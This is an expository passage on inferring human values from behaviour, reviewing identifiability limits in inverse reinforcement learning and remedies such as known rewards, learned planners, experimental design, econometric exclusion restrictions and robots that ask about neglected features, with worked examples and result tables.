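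Paul Christiano gave a less formal version of the argument in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks the learner for any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. More accurate predictions don't solve it, because a perfect model of the person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of their mistakes that specifies which parts of their behavior to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't identify those parts.

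Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. He thinks inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. This fits the earlier sections, where the successful experiments mostly involved gridworlds, games and short drives with clear goals.

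Another objection is that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can recognize what someone is trying to do even when they fail. Their program infers goals in a similar way by assuming that people plan with limited foresight. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree, but conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions because they include beliefs about what counts as approximately rational.

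Agreement makes such assumptions a practical starting point, but it doesn't show that they are correct, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A learner could probably rely on shared judgments about someone who puts salt in their coffee by mistake, but less on judgments about someone who avoids a favorable gamble.

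*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the premise that human values are irreducibly complex. People want many things because they lead to other things they want, so a learner that knows some of a person's values can predict others. For example, it could infer that someone wants to avoid a catastrophe even if they have never expressed a view on it. If this is right, a reasonable pair may be simpler than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, which weakens their conjecture. But inferring one value from another already assumes something about the planner, namely that people choose suitable means to their ends. The values in the reversed pair are just as orderly, with all the signs changed, so the structure of values alone cannot exclude that pair.

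All these results concern behavior, but two people who behave identically may still think differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a program and we knew what its variables represented, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so perhaps infer what she wants. With a human Alice, we would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning.

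## What extra information separates values from rationality

To tell whether someone wants what they usually choose, the learner needs either outside information, such as what the person was trying to do on some occasion, or an assumption about how people plan. Watching the person for longer isn't enough, because different explanations can fit the behavior equally well. The added information or assumption can rule out some of these explanations, but it can also mislead the learner if it is wrong.

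### Known rewards

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. It points out that a learner using a model with only random noise can't infer whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Given that the student wanted to meet the deadline, a learner can infer that the delay was a mistake and expect the same mistake in the student's next project.

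In the two-option example, a known-reward task can raise the limit on the learner's confidence. Suppose again that one person in ten is anti-rational ($\beta=-0.5$) and the others have $\beta=0.5$. The learner watches someone make ten choices between options whose rewards it knows, and the person picks the better one seven times. This result is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable for an ordinary person as for an anti-rational one, so the probability that the person is anti-rational falls from 10% to 1.5%. On a new task with unknown rewards, the learner's confidence can now approach 98.5% instead of 90%.

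When rewards are known, behavior can also reveal beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that treats winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, their serve directions then reveal how they think each direction affects their chance of winning.

However, the reward that is assumed to be known may be wrong. A tennis player may want to save energy for the next game, and a participant in an experiment may care more about finishing early than about the score. The learner would then mistake a preference for a bias and wrongly correct for it on later tasks. Ghosal and colleagues' method of fitting $\beta$ to assigned rewards carries the same risk.

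### Planning the same way on different tasks

A known-reward task is useful only if the person plans in a similar way elsewhere. Suppose there is a probability $t$ that their behavior on it reveals nothing about how they plan on the new task. Even if unlimited known-reward choices show that someone is not anti-rational there, a probability of $t\varepsilon$ remains that they are anti-rational on the new task, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of anti-rational people. The learner's confidence is therefore limited to

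$$1-t\varepsilon$$

With $t=20\%$ and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the limit is 98%. If $\varepsilon$ is instead one third, the share of people who are drawn toward immediate rewards, the limit is 93%.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person uses the same planner in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases on different tasks. Someone may be patient with investments but impatient with food, so a discount factor measured on one would be wrong for the other.

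Assuming that a person uses the same planner in every environment rules out explanations in which their way of planning changes arbitrarily between environments. It still allows the reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite reward and plans to minimize it, so Shah and colleagues also assume either that the learner knows the reward on some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Assuming near-optimality makes the reversed explanation implausible and requires no known rewards, but it is a poor assumption for people who make large, systematic mistakes.

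### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could use these assumptions to discover a bias that nobody had described in advance. They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates repeated updates of state values. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Gradient descent can fit that policy to the observed one by adjusting the network's weights when the reward is known, or by adjusting the reward while the weights are held fixed.

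The method for known rewards trains the planner on tasks where both the reward and the policy are known, then freezes the planner and infers the rewards on the remaining tasks. The method for unknown rewards trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to get initial estimates of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator. The assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal affects only this starting point, so later training can move away from it.

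The experiments used random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares with nonzero rewards. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, myopic, naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, overconfident about where its moves would take it, and underconfident about where they would take it. Each kind had a version that chose the best action by its own calculations and a version with Boltzmann noise. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a policy for one gridworld. In the known-reward method, 7,000 of these came with rewards, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

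Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward obtained, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows averages over ten runs, separately for demonstrators with and without Boltzmann noise.

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
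| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learns both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. But for demonstrators without noise, learning the planner did barely better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, which is enough to do well on the task. Learning the bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learner obtained over 98% of the maximum for both the naive and the sophisticated kind, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator.

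The result without the optimal start shows that predictive accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a learner has inferred the reward. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and used the inferred planner and reward to predict the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the learner without the optimal start predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, more than any other method, while the learner with it predicted 63.6%. Joint training only requires the planner and reward to fit the behavior together, so the inferred reward doesn't have to be higher on squares that the demonstrator wants to reach.

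The neural network also made planning less accurate. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner for an optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward obtained 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards and 88.5% for joint training. But the exact planner correctly predicted only 25.7% of the actions, little better than guessing among the five available. Several actions are often equally good, so a learner can know what the demonstrator wants and still predict the wrong action.

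The exact planner did better than both learned planners on every demonstrator without noise, including the biased ones. It averaged 95.8% on these demonstrators but only 48.1% on the noisy ones. Inferring the noise level with an exact planner might have combined the advantages of both approaches, but Shah and colleagues didn't test this. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some assumptions about human biases as well as flexible models.

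The known-reward method also needs a demonstrator to complete 7,000 tasks for calibration, far more than any person would. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each one kept the same bias in every gridworld. The methods return a single reward and planner, so the experiments don't test whether a posterior over rewards and planners would be calibrated.

### Environments that expose a bias

Which tasks the person performs matters more when there are fewer demonstrations. Suppose again that a third of people have $\beta=0.5$ and a pull toward immediate rewards, and the rest have $\beta=0.85$ and no pull. The learner knows that B is worth 1 more than A. If only A is immediate, people with the pull choose A 70% of the time and the others choose it 30% of the time. If both options arrive at the same time, those rates are 38% and 30%, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the pull from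 the choice.

Bayesian experimental design chooses the environment $e$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e)=H(\phi)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\phi\mid D,e)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the learner is about the demonstrator parameters $\phi$. The formula subtracts the expected uncertainty after the observation from the uncertainty before it. In this example, one choice with A immediate has about 24 times the expected information gain of one with both options at the same time.

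*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applies this to planning horizon and working memory. It uses Mouselab, a task where a person sees a tree of hidden rewards, each worth −4, −2, 2 or 4. The person can spend 1 point to reveal a reward, as often as they like, and then chooses a path through the tree. A larger tree gives people who plan further ahead more opportunity to behave differently from those who plan less far ahead.

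In one test, simulated people planned one, two or three steps ahead, and the learner saw five attempts by each. The table gives the results for trees with two branches at each point.

| Depth of tree | Average probability of the true horizon | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 63.6% | 72.0% |

In the smallest tree, people with different horizons behaved the same way, so the learner's probabilities stayed at one third. The deepest tree was the most informative on average, but it left at least one pair of horizons almost indistinguishable. The tree of depth 5 separated its hardest pair much better. Shallower trees often gave more information per click, which matters if the participant's time is limited.

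When the learner inferred horizon and memory together in the smallest tree, its probabilities didn't change from the prior, and its best guess was right for only one in six people overall. That guess was right for everyone with a horizon of one step and the smaller memory, which Dubey and colleagues take to mean that small environments can reliably identify simple strategies. But with six equally probable combinations, the learner would get the same results if it broke ties by always guessing that combination.

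Computing the expected information gain requires simulating many datasets and computing a posterior for each. Dubey and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how informative each tree would be, and its ranking mostly agreed with the exact calculation. Choosing the largest tree worked equally well in their main comparison, so any advantage from the network would have to appear in less regular environments.

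The rewards were known, the people were simulated, and the learner's model of planning was correct. With real people, the environment might change how they plan. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that strategic reasoning depends heavily on context. A deep tree may encourage people to look further ahead than they do in daily life, so a planning horizon measured with one might not apply outside the experiment.

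### Variables that change only the future

Economists face the same problem when they infer the discount factor, which measures how much people care about the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) prove in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that choices alone don't reveal it. For any discount factor, any distribution of the random influences on choice, and any rewards for one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the remaining actions fits the data. For example, someone who saves for retirement could have a discount factor of zero and simply enjoy saving.

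An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable affects future rewards but not the current one. If people respond to that variable, they must care about the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) mentions a study of textbook demand that used the expected resale price as this variable.

Suppose a student decides whether to buy a textbook and later decides whether to sell it. Let $x$ be the resale price, $u(x)$ the immediate reward of buying, and $m(x)$ the expected benefit of being able to sell later. If not buying is worth zero and $\beta=1$, then

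$$\ln\frac{P(\text{buy}\mid x)}{P(\text{not buy}\mid x)} = u(x)+\gamma\,m(x)$$

Students have nothing to plan for after the second decision, so their choices there reveal $m(x)$. If keeping the book is worth zero, the Boltzmann model gives $m(x)=-\ln P(\text{keep}\mid x)$. For example, if 90% of owners sell when the price is high and 50% sell when it is low, $m$ is 2.30 at the high price and 0.69 at the low one.

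Now suppose 80% of students buy the book when the resale price is high and 50% when it is low. The log-odds of buying are 1.39 and 0. Without further assumptions, any $\gamma$ fits, because $u(x)$ can make up the difference. With $\gamma=0$, the students would just enjoy buying books that have a high resale price. The exclusion restriction requires $u(x)$ to be the same at both prices, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

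$$\gamma=\frac{1.39-0}{2.30-0.69}=0.86$$

This result depends on three assumptions. First, the resale price must not affect the immediate reward, but books that keep their value may also be better books. Second, the students must predict the future accurately. If they underestimate the difference in $m$ by 10%, the true discount factor is 0.96. Third, they must be equally reliable in both decisions. If $\beta$ is twice as high when they sell as when they buy, the formula gives half the true discount factor.

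Several resale prices provide a partial check on the assumptions. Every pair of prices should give the same $\gamma$, so a disagreement shows that at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove the assumptions right, because if the immediate reward increases in proportion to $m(x)$, every pair will give the same $\gamma$, which will be too high.

Abbring and Daljord show that such a restriction may not determine $\gamma$ uniquely over a longer period. Later choices then have consequences of their own, so the value of the future also depends on $\gamma$, and the equation for $\gamma$ can have several solutions. Excluding values of $\gamma$ close to 1 leaves a finite number of solutions. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity permanently, there is only one. Magnac and Thesmar had proved uniqueness under a different restriction, on the difference in value between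 two sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord point out that this restriction is hard to interpret and verify, and that applied studies often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result to support the simpler restriction on the immediate reward.

The assumed form of the noise matters too. Abbring and Daljord note that with almost no restrictions on the noise distribution, the discount factor could be anything from 0 to 1. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applications typically combine an exclusion restriction with assumptions about the form of the payoff function. Those assumptions may contribute as much to the estimate as the excluded variable does.

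Present bias adds another unknown. In a common model, people multiply every future reward by an extra factor $b$, in addition to discounting it by $\delta$ for each period of delay. With $b=0.7$ and $\delta=0.95$, a reward one period away is worth 0.665 of its immediate value, and each further period of delay reduces that value by only 5%. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to investigate both factors in a three-period model. The response in the second period depends on $b\delta$, since only one period remains. Two future periods matter in the first period, so the response there provides another equation.

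In *Identification of Time Preferences*, Schneider uses a different source of variation, the probability that something outside a person's control will restrict their choice. Schneider shows that this variation can uniquely determine the discount factor without fixing the reward of a reference action. But the restriction must be independent of what people want. If a shop runs out mainly of popular goods, the risk of finding nothing there is related to the goods' value.

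### Asking for a demonstration of one thing

A person can also overlook something important when a task has several requirements. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but ignore how close it comes to a laptop. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate rationality level for each feature. The probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

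$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,f_i(\xi)\Big)$$

where $f_i(\xi)$ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably the person attends to it. As with $\beta$ and the reward's scale, the demonstrations constrain only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$.

Their method, ASQ, looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the person did or didn't attend to each feature. It then names the features that the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. To infer the reward, it assigns those features a low $\beta_i$ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones. The other features get the reverse. The reward weights $\theta$ are the same for both sets.

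The two vectors of rationality levels come from the instructions, not from joint inference. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values using simulated data. If the person's true $\beta_i$ for the laptop is half the assumed value, the method will tend to infer half the true weight on avoiding the laptop.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table, and the reward depended on the cup's tilt, its height and its distance from a person and a laptop. The learner received 10 initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than methods that asked about random features. The advantage was smaller for some combinations of features, and neglecting a feature did not always make the initial behavior bad.

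The user study had 12 participants and used a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot perform the task, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. Each participant tried all three conditions, with three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. Merker and colleagues measured the change in reward as a share of the full range of true rewards. The change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 without guidance, and −0.016 after participants watched the robot.

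Most of this improvement depended on the changed rationality levels. With the same demonstrations but equal levels for every feature, naming the neglected feature led to a change of −0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the changed levels in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. They don't consider this a fair alternative, because without an explanation the robot has no reason to assume the person attended to the neglected feature. Naming the feature did affect behavior, as participants mostly reported emphasizing it, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem.

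The study didn't test whether the method can recognize when someone really doesn't care about a feature. The researchers had told participants to care about all four features, and the explanation always named the right one. In other settings, someone who doesn't care about the laptop may keep the cup away from it because the robot mentioned it. The learner would then infer a preference that its question created. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters, which may help if people answer accurately.

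### Normative assumptions

Even with well-chosen tasks, someone has to decide which behavior reflects a person's values. The person in the earlier example chooses A 70% of the time when it is available immediately, but only 30% of the time when both options are a month away. With $\beta=1$, the log-odds of choosing A are +0.85 and −0.85. One explanation is that B is worth 0.85 more than A, but immediacy biases the person toward A by 1.69. Another is that A is worth 0.85 more than B, but the person underrates A by 1.69 when it is a month away. The choices show that timing affects the person's judgment, but not which judgment is mistaken.

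A normative assumption can separate values from rationality, for example that choices made well in advance reflect a person's values better than choices made under temptation. This is plausible for someone trying to quit smoking, but less so for someone who plans to work every weekend and then enjoys seeing friends instead. Asking people which choice they endorse helps only if we assume that their considered answer reflects their values better than their behavior does.

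The other remedies often include normative assumptions too. Near-optimality assumes that people mostly do what is good for them by their own standards. Econometric models often assume that one action in each state has a known reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to infer but only 30 independent choice probabilities, so fixing one reward per state leaves 30 unknown rewards. If the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also known, those rewards can be computed from the choice probabilities.

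*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the fixed rewards are wrong, the inferred ones can be wrong even when the model fits perfectly. It describes a study of serialized fiction that assumes quitting a story is worth zero. Suppose quitting is actually unpleasant and worth −1, and the reader's discount factor is 0.9. Reading another episode postpones that unpleasantness, so the model will overestimate the enjoyment of every episode by 0.1.

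Merker and colleagues' robot also relies on a judgment about what people value. When some features may be irrelevant, a language model selects the ones a typical person would consider necessary and treats unclear cases as irrelevant. This avoids pointless questions about a fork or an apple. But if the bowl on the table is a family heirloom, the robot may never ask about it, and its posterior will not include the possibility that the owner wants the cup kept away from the bowl.

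A learner can treat a normative assumption as uncertain and include several versions of it in the joint posterior. If it assigns 80% probability to advance choices being the better guide and 20% to immediate choices, its confidence that the person with the 70% and 30% choices values B more will approach 80%. More choices of the same kind won't change that limit.
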